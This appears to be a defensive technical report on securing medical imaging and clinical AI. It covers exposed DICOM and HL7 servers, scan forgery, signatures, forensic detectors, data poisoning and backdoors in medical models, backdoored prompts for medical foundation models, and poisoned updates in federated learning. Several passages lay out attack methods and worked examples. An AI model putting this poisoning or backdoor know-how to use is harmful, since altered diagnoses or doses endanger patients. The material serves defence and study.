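In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) found 3,979 medical imaging servers that strangers could reach over the internet, after excluding decoys and other false results. None used encryption, and all accepted connections without checking who was connecting. Unless a server has some further control, anyone who connects can send it a false scan to store. The researchers did not try this because they limited themselves to a harmless connection test. About half of the servers showed no sign of maintenance over five months, and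 warning the owners led to only modest improvements.

DICOM devices identify themselves by name, which some administrators may mistake for access control. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves found that 99.56% of 3,627 exposed servers accepted connections that used a default name. Checking names more strictly would help only a little, because devices send them unencrypted and an intruder can copy them.

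Test results, prescriptions and other parts of the record usually travel as separate messages. Most hospitals send them using HL7 version 2, a text format from 1987 that can carry changes to patient records. It has almost no built-in security, so the hospital has to provide the protection. In *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) looked for exposed systems that used DICOM, HL7 or FHIR, a newer web-based format for health records. They found 903 HL7 services with faulty or missing login checks, and 94.4% of all the exposed systems did not support encryption.

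So far there is little sign that attackers are looking for HL7 or FHIR message systems. Brüggemann and colleagues ran a decoy server for nine months and logged 3,425 DICOM requests, nearly all of them connection tests or searches, but no HL7 or FHIR requests. However, the decoy was not presented as a hospital's server, so it could attract only people scanning the internet at large.

These counts all leave out systems that only an insider can reach. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020) conclude in their literature review, *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, that hospitals don't commonly encrypt routine imaging traffic on those systems either. If an old scanner can't encrypt its output, a small gateway computer can do it. The hospital should then inspect the traffic to confirm that it is unreadable. This encryption protects files only in transit, so it doesn't protect them from an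 intruder who is already in the PACS.

### Storing hashes

A hash computed when a scan is captured is useful only if an intruder cannot replace it along with the scan, so it should be stored on a separate system that PACS administrators cannot write to. If one hash covers the whole file, even correcting a misspelled name changes it. Keeping separate hashes for the pixels and the patient's details lets staff correct the name without raising doubts about the image.

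Messages can be checked in the same way. If the laboratory keeps its own results, a nightly comparison with the patient record will show any potassium value that was changed in transit or afterwards. The comparison does not help if an intruder can write to both databases.

### What a DICOM signature proves

A digital signature protects the hash. The scanner calculates a hash of the image and encrypts it with a private key, a number that the scanner keeps secret. Any viewer can decrypt the hash with the matching public key and compare it with a new hash of the image. A certificate attached to the file identifies the public key's owner.

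The security part of the DICOM standard (2024) defines a "creator" signature for detecting changes to a scan. If the signature is valid, the pixels have not changed since the device that holds the key created the file. Checking the signature would have exposed changes CT-GAN made in the archive or on the network.

A valid signature does not necessarily show whose scan it is. The standard requires every creator signature to cover certain fields, including the pixels, equipment details and study identifiers, but not the patient's name or hospital number. If the manufacturer signs only the required fields, an intruder could put a cancer patient's scan under a healthy person's name and the signature would still be valid. Manufacturers are allowed to sign the name and hospital number too, and buyers should ask them to, although the hospital will then need a way to sign legitimate corrections.

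A signature, like a hash, cannot show that the original was true. A scanner will sign an image of the wrong patient or of a medical dummy. If malware alters the image on the scanner's own computer before it is signed, the forgery gets a valid signature. The standard also has an "authorization" signature, which DICOM (2026) ties to the certificate of a technician or physician. This records who approved the image, but that person may also have been deceived.

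An attacker can also delete the signature. Eichelberg and colleagues point out that in an archive that mixes signed and unsigned images, the altered scan looks like any other unsigned one. The viewing software therefore needs a list of which scanners sign their images and should warn the radiologist when an expected signature is missing.

Digital signatures also typically stay useful for only a few years, according to Eichelberg and colleagues, because computers get faster and researchers find weaknesses in old methods. A certified timestamp from an outside service can extend that period by recording that the hash existed on a given date. The current base rules, DICOM (2026), still permit two old hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, with a note that MD5's inventors advise against using it. Buyers can require SHA-256 or stronger in their purchasing contracts.

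Watermarks, which hide a faint code in the pixels, are harder to remove. But they degrade the image, there is no standard for them, and a model trained on both marked and unmarked scans might learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease.

Few hospitals seem to use signatures. Mirsky and colleagues had never seen them used in a PACS, although some suppliers offered the feature. Eichelberg and colleagues found that very few scanners could sign images. In their view, hospitals don't ask for signatures because most of their equipment can't handle them, and manufacturers don't add the feature because hospitals don't ask for it. Managing the keys is also difficult because no accepted standard existed for renewing certificates automatically across a PACS.

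An expert interviewed in Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* wanted manufacturers to digitally sign every image and receiving systems to check every signature. The PACS security specialists covered in Diagnostic Imaging's *Protecting PACS and Medical Imaging* held off on recommending signatures because too many questions remained open. These are informed impressions from 2019 and 2020, not a survey of products, so a buyer should ask about signature support in each product.

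### Reading access logs

An access log, or audit trail, records who created, opened, changed or sent each file. According to Eichelberg and colleagues, the DICOM standard did not let a viewing workstation send its user's identity to the PACS until 2004. DICOM now has a standard format for log entries.

For a suspect CT scan, the useful log entries would show that the file came from a machine other than the scanner, that a second copy replaced the first, or that someone edited the scan between capture and the radiologist's report. If a nurse typed a false blood pressure reading, the log would show who entered the number and when, but not that it was wrong.

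Logs don't show that a scan was changed on its way to the archive, because the archive records what looks like a normal delivery. Comparing the archive's copy with one still on the scanner would reveal the change. An intruder will also want to edit the log, so the hospital should keep it on a separate, well-protected server.

### Comparing with earlier scans

A radiologist has some reason to doubt a 14 mm nodule that was not on a scan two months earlier. A large nodule that disappears without treatment is also suspicious, although some, such as those caused by infection, clear up on their own. Bones and blood vessels that don't match those on the earlier scan suggest that the images belong to someone else.

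Comparing a scan with the patient's earlier scans works even if nobody hashed or signed the files, but an attacker can prepare for it. Mirsky and colleagues found that their software could produce nodules of a chosen size, which would let a forger make a false cancer appear to grow from one scan to the next. An intruder in the hospital's image archive (PACS) could also alter the old scans. The comparison should therefore use a copy the intruder could not have reached, such as an offline backup or a scan held by another hospital.

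Many patients have no earlier scan for comparison. If a patient's first scan would lead to lung surgery and something about the file looks wrong, a repeat scan sent by a different route is worth the extra radiation.

### Forensic detectors and unfamiliar generators

A forensic detector looks for traces that a forger's software has left in the image. It doesn't require the scanner manufacturer's cooperation, and it can examine old scans that nobody digitally signed. Detectors built for ordinary photographs work poorly on medical scans. Mirsky and colleagues tried one that looks for disturbances in a camera's characteristic noise. It did not work on their altered CT scans without adaptation, because the calculation that turns X-ray measurements into a CT image changes the noise.

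Detectors trained on medical fakes may learn patterns specific to the generators in their training data and miss fakes from other generators. *HexMIL* (2026) describes this as a continuing problem for medical detectors. Its own detector is trained on CT volumes altered by one generator and tested on volumes altered by others. This is the right kind of test because a forger is unlikely to use the generator that the defender trained on.

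*MedForge* (2026) reports some of the more encouraging results. Its detector scored above 89% in both accuracy and F1 on four collections of fakes from generators not used in its training. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Older detectors did much worse on the same images.

The 89% may overstate how well the detector works. Two of the four collections contained only fakes, so the researchers added an equal number of real chest X-rays from a separate source. A detector could score well on such a mixture partly by recognising which collection an image came from. A hospital testing a detector should use real and altered versions of scans from its own machines.

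Anyone assessing a detector should check whether its error rates apply to single images or to whole scans. *CTForensics* presents a detector for single CT images and leaves complete volumes to future work. The scans in CT-GAN's first trial averaged 224 images. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of single images would raise an average of about 11 false alarms per genuine scan of that length.

### Why most alarms are false

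Forensic detectors have the same problem as the detector for altered pathology images: when forgeries are rare, most alarms are false. Assume that 1 scan in 10,000 is false, and that a detector has 95% sensitivity (it flags 95% of false scans) and 95% specificity (it passes 95% of genuine ones). Among a million scans:

- 100 are false, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are genuine, and the detector flags 5% of them, or 49,995.
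- Of the 50,090 alarms in all, 95 are real, which is about 1 in 530.

A hospital that takes 200 CT scans a day would get about ten false alarms daily and one falsified scan every 50 days. Asking a radiologist to recheck each flagged scan would be slow and probably useless, since radiologists who had been warned about tampering still did badly at spotting removed cancers. It would be better for software to check the scan's hash or signature and involve a person only if that check fails or is impossible.

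The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true rate could be much lower. At 1 in a million, only about 1 alarm in 53,000 would be real. Even at 1 in 10,000, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.99% for half the alarms to be real. An accuracy of 89% on unfamiliar generators suggests that this is far beyond what is possible now.

The same detector is much more useful on scans that are already suspect. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the scans with a missing signature or an odd log entry is falsified. With 95% sensitivity and specificity, half of the detector's alarms would be correct, and only about 1 in 360 of the scans that passed would be falsified. This assumes that the detector makes no more mistakes on these scans than on others. If the signatures are missing because the images came from an old scanner with unusual noise, that noise may also cause the detector to wrongly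 flag many of them.

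## Checking training data and models for poisoning and hidden triggers

A forged scan can end up in a training set even if the forger never thought about the model. An attacker who wants to corrupt the model will choose records for their effect on training, and those records may look normal to a radiologist.

### Kinds of poisoning

In availability poisoning, an attacker makes a model less accurate for patients in general, for example by reversing many training labels at random. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to cause specific mistakes, such as missed cases of pneumothorax in one group of patients, without changing the model's other answers.

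To plant a backdoor, an attacker might add a trigger, such as a small white square, to some of the training chest X-rays that show a pneumothorax and label them "clear". The model learns to associate the square with that label, so anyone who can add the square to a new X-ray can make the model miss a pneumothorax.

An audit could find those false labels, but in clean-label poisoning every label is correct. The attacker makes faint changes to clear films so that the network's internal representation of them nearly matches its representation of a particular film with a pneumothorax. A model trained on the altered films learns to call the pneumothorax film clear too. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) names two such methods, PoisonFrog and Bullseye Polytope, and notes that their altered images also work against networks with other architectures. Clean-label poisoning can be used for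 a targeted attack or to plant a backdoor.

### Poisoning as two nested problems

To choose false records well, an attacker has to predict how training will respond to them. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write this as one optimisation inside another:

choose D_p to maximise W(D′, θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ D_p, θ)

D is the genuine training data, D_p is the set of false records, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The second line is ordinary training, in which the developer minimises the loss L without knowing that some of the data is false. The first line is the attacker's search for the false records that most increase the trained model's error, W, on a set of genuine cases, D′. In availability poisoning, D′ is a broad sample of patients. In targeted poisoning, it contains only the cases the attacker wants the model to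 get wrong.

Suppose a hospital predicts the dose of a drug from one measurement, x, by fitting a straight line through the origin. Its ten past patients have x from 1 to 10, and each needed a dose equal to x. The best-fitting slope is the sum of x times dose, divided by the sum of x squared:

385 ÷ 385 = 1

One false record, with x = 10 and a dose of 30, adds 300 to the top and 100 to the bottom:

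685 ÷ 485 ≈ 1.41

The model now recommends doses that are 41% too high for everyone. Calculating the slope is the inner problem, and choosing the record (10, 30) is the outer problem. If the software accepts values of x from 1 to 10 and doses from 0 to 30, no other single record does as much damage. Jagielski and colleagues also found that the most effective false records lie near the extremes of the permitted ranges.

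### The warfarin experiment

Jagielski and colleagues tested data poisoning on dose prediction for warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies widely between patients. They took 1,400 records from a public dataset, used a third of them for training, and added false records until these made up 20% of the training set. With LASSO, a common form of linear regression, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth. (These figures are described as averages in the paper's text but appear as quantiles in its table.) For someone who needs 30 mg a week, an increase of 139% would mean about 72 mg. When false records made up 8% of the training set, half of the doses still changed by about 75% or more.

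The attacker didn't need the hospital's own data, because false records calculated from a substitute set of patients did slightly more damage to the warfarin models than records calculated from the real training set. A quicker method, which took a fraction of a second, generated false records with the same averages and correlations as the genuine ones, then pushed their values to the extremes. It was usually somewhat less effective.

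A smaller attack is more plausible, because few insiders could supply a fifth of a training set and a pharmacist would probably question doses that had more than doubled. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) revisited warfarin dosing with only 2% false records and still found a significant effect on the predicted doses.

### Early backdoors in medical images

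Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, planted a backdoor in a network that detects 14 conditions on chest X-rays. They added a three-by-three block of black pixels to 40% of the training films and labelled those films with the condition they had chosen. The trained network reported that condition, with at least 60% confidence, on 99.9% of films that had the block but not the condition. The block also worked at random positions. The same measure reached 57% in the control without triggers, so a tester should always measure how often the model gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is absent.

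Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, made the trigger harder to see than a black block on an X-ray by spreading it over the whole image. Any image can be separated into components called frequencies, each with a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). The researchers mixed the low-frequency amplitudes of an everyday photograph into a medical image and left the phases unchanged, so the anatomy stayed in place. When they poisoned 10% of the training images for a model that sorts skin lesions into eight types, the model assigned 99.5% of images with the trigger to the type they had chosen.

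The method worked less well on other tasks. In a model that outlines kidney tumours on CT, the trigger made 71% of tumour pixels pass as healthy kidney after the researchers poisoned 30% of the training data. In a model that finds artefacts in endoscopy video, the trigger worked on only 17% of artefacts. The attacker also needed some control over training, not just the data. Without a special training step, other everyday photographs set off the skin model's backdoor 83% of the time, which would have made it easier to discover. The extra step cut that to 7%. A company that trains models for hospitals could add this step, but a technician who can only submit images could not.

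### Backdoors in prompts for medical foundation models

Many hospitals adapt an existing foundation model instead of training their own network. Some of these models compare an image with a short description of each possible diagnosis and choose the closest match. In prompt learning, a developer leaves the model unchanged and trains only a prompt, a short list of numbers that goes in front of the name of each diagnosis. Prompt learning needs few labelled images and produces a file small enough to share easily.

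*BAPLE++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack called BAPLe that puts the backdoor in the prompt. The attacker adjusts the prompt and a faint noise pattern together, so that the model diagnoses ordinary images correctly but gives the attacker's chosen diagnosis when an image contains the pattern. A dishonest company could plant the backdoor in a prompt it trains for a clinic, or an attacker could post a backdoored prompt in a public repository.

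Khan and colleagues used 32 images per diagnosis and poisoned 5% of them, which is about three images if there are two diagnoses. They tested two chest X-ray models, MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP, and two pathology models, PLIP and QuiltNet, each on three datasets. With the trigger present, the models gave the attacker's diagnosis for 82% to 100% of images from other classes, compared with 17% to 73% for the *FIBA* method under the same restrictions. Khan and colleagues call their noise imperceptible, but the full trigger also includes a 24-by-24-pixel patch in the bottom-left corner, which a person could notice.

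The researchers then moved each backdoored prompt and its trigger, unchanged, to a different model. On BioMedCLIP, the success rate of backdoors made on MedCLIP was less than ten percentage points below that of backdoors made on BioMedCLIP itself. Backdoors moved from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP became much weaker. Between the two pathology models, the result depended mostly on the dataset. On DigestPath, a set of digestive-tract slides, the backdoor kept nearly all its strength, but accuracy on ordinary images changed substantially, which might lead a hospital to reject the prompt.

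Their defence, DePLe, trains a new prompt on a small set of clean images while pushing it away from the suspect one. It minimises

(error on clean images) − (distance between the new and old prompts' representations of each diagnosis)

DePLe worked best for MedCLIP on COVID-19 X-rays, where it cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.6% to 5.1%. It worked least well for QuiltNet on colorectal slides, where the rate fell only from 95.5% to 66.6%. In nine of the twelve tests, it did better than all four simpler defences, such as blurring or compressing the image. Accuracy on ordinary images usually held steady or rose, and the largest loss was about six points.

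Some of the attack's remaining success may come from the noise rather than the prompt, because strong noise can mislead even an unchanged image model, as in an ordinary evasion attack. Even so, a hospital shouldn't call a prompt repaired if the model still gives the attacker's answer half the time. Khan and colleagues did not test DePLe against attacks designed to beat it, leaving that to future work. A hospital with enough clean images to run DePLe could also train a new prompt from scratch, and should compare the two.

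### Why clean accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) trained a small network to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Adding a bright square to the corner of 1% of the training images, about 47 of them, was enough to plant a backdoor. The table compares this result with the others.

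| Experiment | Training images poisoned | Clean performance, without → with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nwadike and colleagues, chest X-rays | 40% | AUROC 0.846 → 0.851 | 99.9% |
| Feng and colleagues, skin lesions | 10% | 86.2% → 85.4% | 99.5% |
| Tamang, small chest X-rays | 1% | 86.6% → 86.9% | 98.9% |
| Khan and colleagues, MedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 5% | 82.2% → 81.3% | 99.6% |
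| Khan and colleagues, MedCLIP, MIMIC X-rays | 5% | 58.5% → 47.2% | 99.1% |

The success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class. Feng and colleagues counted all images with the trigger, while the others excluded those that already belonged to that class.

Only the loss of accuracy in the last row would alarm a buyer. In the other rows, accuracy changes by less than one point, about as much as it might vary if a developer trained the same model twice. A test set without triggers never activates the backdoor, so testing on it can't measure how often the backdoor works.

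A test set taken from the poisoned archive can make a backdoored model look better than a clean one. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 films have the trigger and a false label. A clean model that is 95% accurate gets about 9,405 of the other 9,900 films right but matches only about 5 of the false labels, so it scores 94.1%. A backdoored model that is just as accurate on ordinary films matches all 100 false labels and scores 95.05%, so a hospital comparing the scores would choose it. Test films should therefore come from a source that contributors to the training set cannot write to.

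A backdoor may also be hard to detect from the model's accuracy after release. When Nwadike and colleagues put the trigger on 1% of test films, the network's best AUROC was 0.847, against 0.851 on clean films. It fell to 0.761 when 10% of films had the trigger. An attacker who used the backdoor for a few chosen patients would not visibly change the monthly accuracy figures.

### Eight scenarios and their estimated delays

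*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) tries to estimate how long poisoning attacks would last in practice. It uses 41 security studies to build eight scenarios. In five of them, the attacker is an insider whose job already gives them access to the data.

| What the attacker poisons | Attacker | Estimated time to detection | Stated confidence |
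|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays for a pneumonia model | Insider with PACS access | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Feedback used to adapt a clinical language model | Insider with access to the feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Feedback to an operating-room scheduling agent | Insider | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Joint training of a pathology model | One compromised institution | Over a year | Medium |
| Medical records, through fake patients whose visits an AI scribe writes up | Organised group | Over a year, or never | Low |
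| Past organ-transplant decisions | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| Past triage records from a crisis | Insider | Over a year | Low |
| A commercial foundation model | State, competitor or vendor's insider | Over a year | Medium |

The fake-patient scenario describes an attack that could succeed without breaking into any computer system. Between 200 and 500 recruits would visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms, at a total cost of $20,000 to $200,000. Software would accurately record what they said. A hospital would have to compare visits across patients to notice the pattern, and many hospitals avoid large-scale comparisons like this for fear of breaching privacy law. The paper describes the legal difficulties as substantial but not insurmountable, and notes that the scenario has no precedent.

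The experiments tested whether poisoning works. In the studies behind the scenarios, 100 to 500 poisoned samples typically gave attackers success rates of 60% to 95%, and the paper argues that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. Most of these studies were laboratory tests on general benchmarks, and some used medical images.

The detection delays, by contrast, are based on expert judgment, according to the paper's methods note, which calls the scenarios projections, not documented incidents. One summary in the paper nevertheless lists "6 to 12 months" among its empirical findings. None of the eight scenarios has a "high" confidence rating. A hospital can still reasonably use the delays to decide how long to keep old training data and models, so that investigators have earlier versions to compare.

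### Provenance and label audits

The checks work best when they start with the data, beginning with its provenance, and then move to the model. For every training record, the hospital should log the source device, who submitted the record, the date, where the label came from, and the file's hash at capture. Software can then find files that changed after capture, files that nobody can trace, and sudden bursts of similar records from one person.

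An insider's false records would pass a provenance check, because they come from an authorised person at the hospital. Provenance records still let the hospital later remove everything a suspect contributed. For a downloaded model or prompt, a valid digital signature shows who supplied the file but not whether the supplier trained it honestly. Developing the model in-house doesn't solve these problems, because the same insiders can access the data and the developers usually start from a network trained by someone else.

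In a label audit, a radiologist reads a sample of training films without seeing the labels, and the hospital investigates any film where the reading and the label disagree. If 250 films in a million have false labels and the radiologist recognises every one, an audit of 300 random films has about a 7% chance of finding one. The hospital would need to check about 12,000 films for a 95% chance.

Sampling each label separately is more efficient, because a backdoor attack usually moves images into one class. In Tamang's experiment, the 47 poisoned images were 1% of the training set but 3.7% of the images labeled "normal". A sample of 100 images from that class would have had a 98% chance of including a poisoned one, compared with 63% for 100 images from the whole training set.

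Label audits miss clean-label poisoning. They also miss forged images whose labels match the forgery, such as an X-ray with a fake pneumothorax that the radiologist reported in good faith.

### Outliers and unusual representations

Outlier checks look for records that don't fit the rest. In the dosing example, the false dose of 30 stands out. If the hospital rejects any dose above 15, the attacker can instead add four records with x = 10 and a dose of 15, which raises the slope to 985 ÷ 785, or about 1.25. At x = 10 the line now predicts 12.55. The false records are 2.45 away from it and the honest record with a dose of 10 is 2.55 away, so deleting the single worst-fitting record would remove the honest one.

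Jagielski and colleagues designed a method called TRIM for this problem. It fits the model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, fits the model again to those, and repeats until the result stops changing. If the hospital starts from the line with a slope of 1.25 and drops the four worst-fitting records, it removes the honest patient's record and three of the four false ones. The slope falls to 1.13. All four false records now fit worse than any genuine one, so the next round drops exactly those four and the slope returns to 1.

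In the researchers' tests, TRIM kept the model's error within 1% of what it would have been without poisoning. Older methods were unreliable, and on house-price data one of them led to more than three times the error of an undefended model. But TRIM's user has to know roughly how many records are false. TRIM may also discard the records of patients whose doses are real but unusual, which would make the model worse for people like them.

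For images, the outliers that help detect poisoning are in the network's internal representations. Tamang tested two methods that each examine all the training images with the same label. Activation clustering divides their representations into two groups and flags the smaller group if it contains at most 35% of the images. Spectral signature analysis finds the direction in which the representations vary most and gives high scores to images whose representations lie far along it.

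On the small chest X-rays, clustering found more than 99% of the poisoned images on average at every poisoning rate tested and flagged no images when the data was clean. On CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday photographs, it found none of the poisoned images when these made up 10% of the training set, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. The spectral scores were barely better than chance, so combining the methods didn't help. With no poisoning, clustering wrongly flagged at least 3% of the photographs in two of five training runs.

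The 35% limit may explain why clustering failed. If a class makes up a share q of the data, and the attacker adds poisoned images equal to a share p of the whole dataset, the poisoned share of that class is

p ÷ (q + p)

This was 28% on the chest X-rays at the highest poisoning rate, but 50% on the photographs. If the explanation is right, clustering is more likely to miss poisoning in the classes for rare diseases. If 1% of films have a certain label and an attacker moves another 0.6% of films into that class, the false films make up 37.5% of it, and clustering with this limit flags nothing. A label audit of the class would find them almost at once, so it is worth doing even when the software reports no problem. The spectral method doesn't use the limit, so its failure remains unexplained.

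Both methods need the training data and access to the model's internals, so a hospital that buys a finished product has to ask the supplier to run them. They may also miss backdoors in prompts. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, images with the trigger did not cluster together, probably because the prompt produced part of the backdoor's effect.

### Searching for the trigger

A trigger search doesn't need the poisoned data. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method, looks for a small patch for each class that would make the model assign images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it may have a backdoor. Feng and colleagues tried the method on four backdoored skin models, using its usual alarm threshold of 2. The model with a plain white patch scored 2.56. The other three scored between 1.26 and 1.89 and were not flagged, with the *FIBA* model scoring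 lowest.

Two other methods had similar trouble. The first removes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean images, because they may hold the backdoor. After 40% of the neurons in one layer were removed, the white patch worked less than 10% of the time, but the *FIBA* trigger still worked more than 90% of the time even after 80% were removed. The second overlays different pictures on a suspect image and flags the image if the model's answer doesn't change. It detected the two visible triggers but missed the two invisible ones.

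Radiologists could also look at heat maps that show which parts of an image most influenced the model's answer. In the experiment by Nwadike and colleagues, the highlighted area moved from the lungs towards the black block over the breastbone. The *FIBA* trigger covers the whole image, so heat maps from the poisoned model looked much like those from a clean one. Heat maps are also unhelpful when the trigger lies where a doctor would expect the model to look.

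A search that finds no hidden trigger rules out little more than small visible patches. Nwadike and colleagues also note that the searches available to them assumed that a model gives one answer per image, while a chest X-ray model may report several conditions at once.

### Comparing independently trained models

A model from another supplier, trained on other data, is unlikely to have the same backdoor as the hospital's model, so the hospital can run both on the same films and investigate where their outputs differ. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* proposes adding older versions of the hospital's own model to the comparison. If one supplier's model differs from all the others, poisoning is a possible cause. If every current model differs from the older versions in the same way, a real change in patients or practice is more likely.

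The paper describes this proposal as unvalidated and gives no figures for its cost or false alarms. Even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases, and if models disagreed as often, a few films with a trigger would be hard to pick out from the ordinary disagreements. It makes more sense to look for disagreements that cluster around one patient group, referring doctor or scanner.

Comparing the outputs of two suppliers' models fails as a check for backdoors if the models aren't independent. Both suppliers may have started from the same foundation model or trained on the same public X-rays. Even with independent models, a backdoor causes no disagreement until someone uses the trigger.

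### Retraining

If the other checks suggest poisoning, the hospital should return to the last version of the data it trusts, remove the suspect records and retrain the model from a clean starting point. Continuing to train the existing model on good data takes less computing but may leave a backdoor in place. Retraining from the same foundation model may also leave it in place.

Retraining doesn't remove false records that the earlier checks missed, and the new model will learn the same backdoor from them. If investigators have found the trigger, they should add it to a set of clean films and compare how often the new model gives the attacker's answer with and without it. If they haven't, the hospital can leave out one contributor's records at a time, retrain, and see whether the suspicious errors disappear. This is practical for a dosing formula, which takes a fraction of a second to fit,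 but for a large imaging network it may be practical only for the few contributors already under suspicion because of the provenance records.

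## Guarding models that several hospitals train or share

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model together while each keeps its own patients' data. A hospital that suspects poisoning can inspect its own training records or retrain without some of them, but it cannot do this with the other hospitals' records, so it depends on their honesty and computer security.

### One round of federated learning

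A central server sends every hospital a copy of the current model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' data and returns an update, a list of how much each parameter changed. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, applies the average to the shared model and starts the next round.

Someone who controls one hospital can poison its local data, or skip the training and send any numbers they like. Suppose five hospitals send these changes for one parameter:

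1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, −10

The average is −1.2, so the parameter moves the wrong way even though four of the five hospitals agree. If the attacker at the fifth hospital can guess the others' updates, they can set the average to any value t by sending 5t − 4. Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, cite earlier research in which one participant planted a backdoor in a single round by replacing the shared model.

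### Robust aggregation and the unusual hospital

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. The median takes the middle value for each parameter. Krum keeps the update closest to its nearest neighbours. Centred clipping pulls distant updates towards a reference point before averaging. The table shows the result of each rule for the five updates, then for a second case in which the fifth hospital is honest but treats unusual patients and sends 3.0. For clipping, the reference point is 1.0 and the maximum distance is 1.

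| Rule | Fifth hospital sends −10 | Fifth hospital sends 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.2 | 1.4 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Centred clipping | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The median and Krum completely exclude both the attacker's update and the unusual hospital's, while clipping lets part of each through. If the unusual hospital treats children and the other four treat adults, a shared model trained with the median or Krum may learn little about children.

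Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured this drawback on data from real hospitals. ("Byzantine" participants are those that may send anything at all.) In a heart disease dataset from four hospitals, the Swiss hospital had only 30 training patients and sent the most unusual updates. The robust rules gave it about half to two-thirds of an equal share of influence. In a skin dataset from six centres, the median instead discounted the largest centre, which held 53.4% of the images.

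The table shows results for the skin dataset. Performance is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each type of lesion. Malkani also trained models without the largest centre to separate two kinds of harm. The third column shows the points lost because the centre's genuine data was missing, and the last shows the further change when the centre attacked, averaged over several attacks.

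| Rule | Accuracy with no attack | Change from missing data | Further change from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 49.6% | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Average, weighted by size | 54.8% | −15.9 | −17.6 |
| Median, equal weights | 44.3% | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Median, weighted by size | 48.9% | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Krum | 23.2% | −7.2 | +5.7 |
| Centred clipping, equal weights | 49.4% | −10.4 | −2.9 |

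The weighted median did worst under attack because one centre held 53.4% of the weight. The method picks the value at which half the total weight has accumulated, so it always picked that centre's value. The other five centres had almost no influence even when every centre was honest. Krum's small gain under attack is not a reason to use it, since it started from 23.2%.

Clipping with equal weights looks best here, although weighting by size scores five points higher when nobody attacks. The models were simple and built on a fixed network, so a federation training a full network should repeat the comparison.

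Small federations have fewer aggregation rules to choose from. Krum needs at least five hospitals to withstand one attacker, and Bulyan, a stricter related rule, needs seven. Malkani notes that the federations in FLamby, a public collection of seven healthcare datasets, have two to six members.

### Poisoned updates in medical experiments

Raggio and colleagues trained a network at four hospitals to turn brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy. They then replaced one hospital's training images with noise. When they combined the hospitals' models by averaging, the typical error at the other three hospitals rose from 69–119 Hounsfield units (the brightness scale of CT) to 504–842. When they used the median instead, the error was 89–118.

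When the images contained only 10% noise, the median had no consistent advantage, probably because so little noise looks like an ordinary difference between scanners. A small error in brightness could still change the calculated radiation dose without making the scan look wrong.

An attacker can also deliberately send updates that look honest. Suppose the four honest updates are 0.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8, with a median of 1.0. A fifth update of 0.5 looks unremarkable, but it moves the median to 0.8, and the attacker can repeat this for every parameter in every round. On the heart data, Malkani tested an attack that stays within the normal spread of honest updates. It lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points when updates were combined by taking the median, and by almost nothing with plain averaging.

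Those attacks made the model worse overall. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in image classifiers that five simulated hospitals trained together. The table shows results for averaging and for FedProx, which discourages large differences between each hospital's model and the shared one. The success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the model classified as the attacker intended.

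| Method and images | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, bowel tissue | 84.7% → 18.7% | 99.9% |
| Averaging, kidney cells | 59.0% → 32.1% | 100% |
| FedProx, bowel tissue | 75.5% → 76.0% | 50.7% |
| FedProx, kidney cells | 46.0% → 45.0% | 99.8% |

The attack on averaging is probably the least dangerous, although its results look the most alarming. A model that gave the attacker's answer for every image, with or without the trigger, could produce the same figures, and any hospital would notice that the model's accuracy had collapsed. The FedProx models kept their accuracy on clean images, so checking it would not reveal the backdoor.

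Fime and colleagues did not test robust aggregation. Research outside medicine suggests that the median would be a poor defence against backdoors. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), both the median and a similar rule left a backdoor working 92.6% of the time. Krum cut this to 16.1% but made ordinary predictions less accurate. *BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests for such attacks, offers the explanation that attackers who poison only a little of their data in each round send updates that barely differ from honest ones.

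### Membership inference on a shared model

Sharing a model can also expose the patients whose data trained it. The main threat is membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a person's record was in the training data. It does the most harm when membership alone reveals a diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) studied attackers who can only submit records to a model and see its outputs.

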